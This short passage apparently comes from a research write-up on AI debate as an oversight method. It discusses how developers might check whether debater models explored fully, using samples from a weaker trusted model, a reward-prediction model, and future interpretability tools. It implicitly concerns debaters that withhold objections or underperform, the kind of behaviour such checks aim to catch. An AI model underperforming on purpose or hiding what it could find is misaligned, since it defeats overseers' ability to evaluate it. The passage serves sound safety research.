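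Another option is to sample many times from a model the developer trusts and use the best samples to estimate how much reward the debaters should have found. This estimate is only a minimum, and a trusted model is probably weaker than the debaters, so it may miss objections only they can make. The researchers also suggest training a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. They strongly expect that a reliable guarantee will require new techniques for examining a model's internals.
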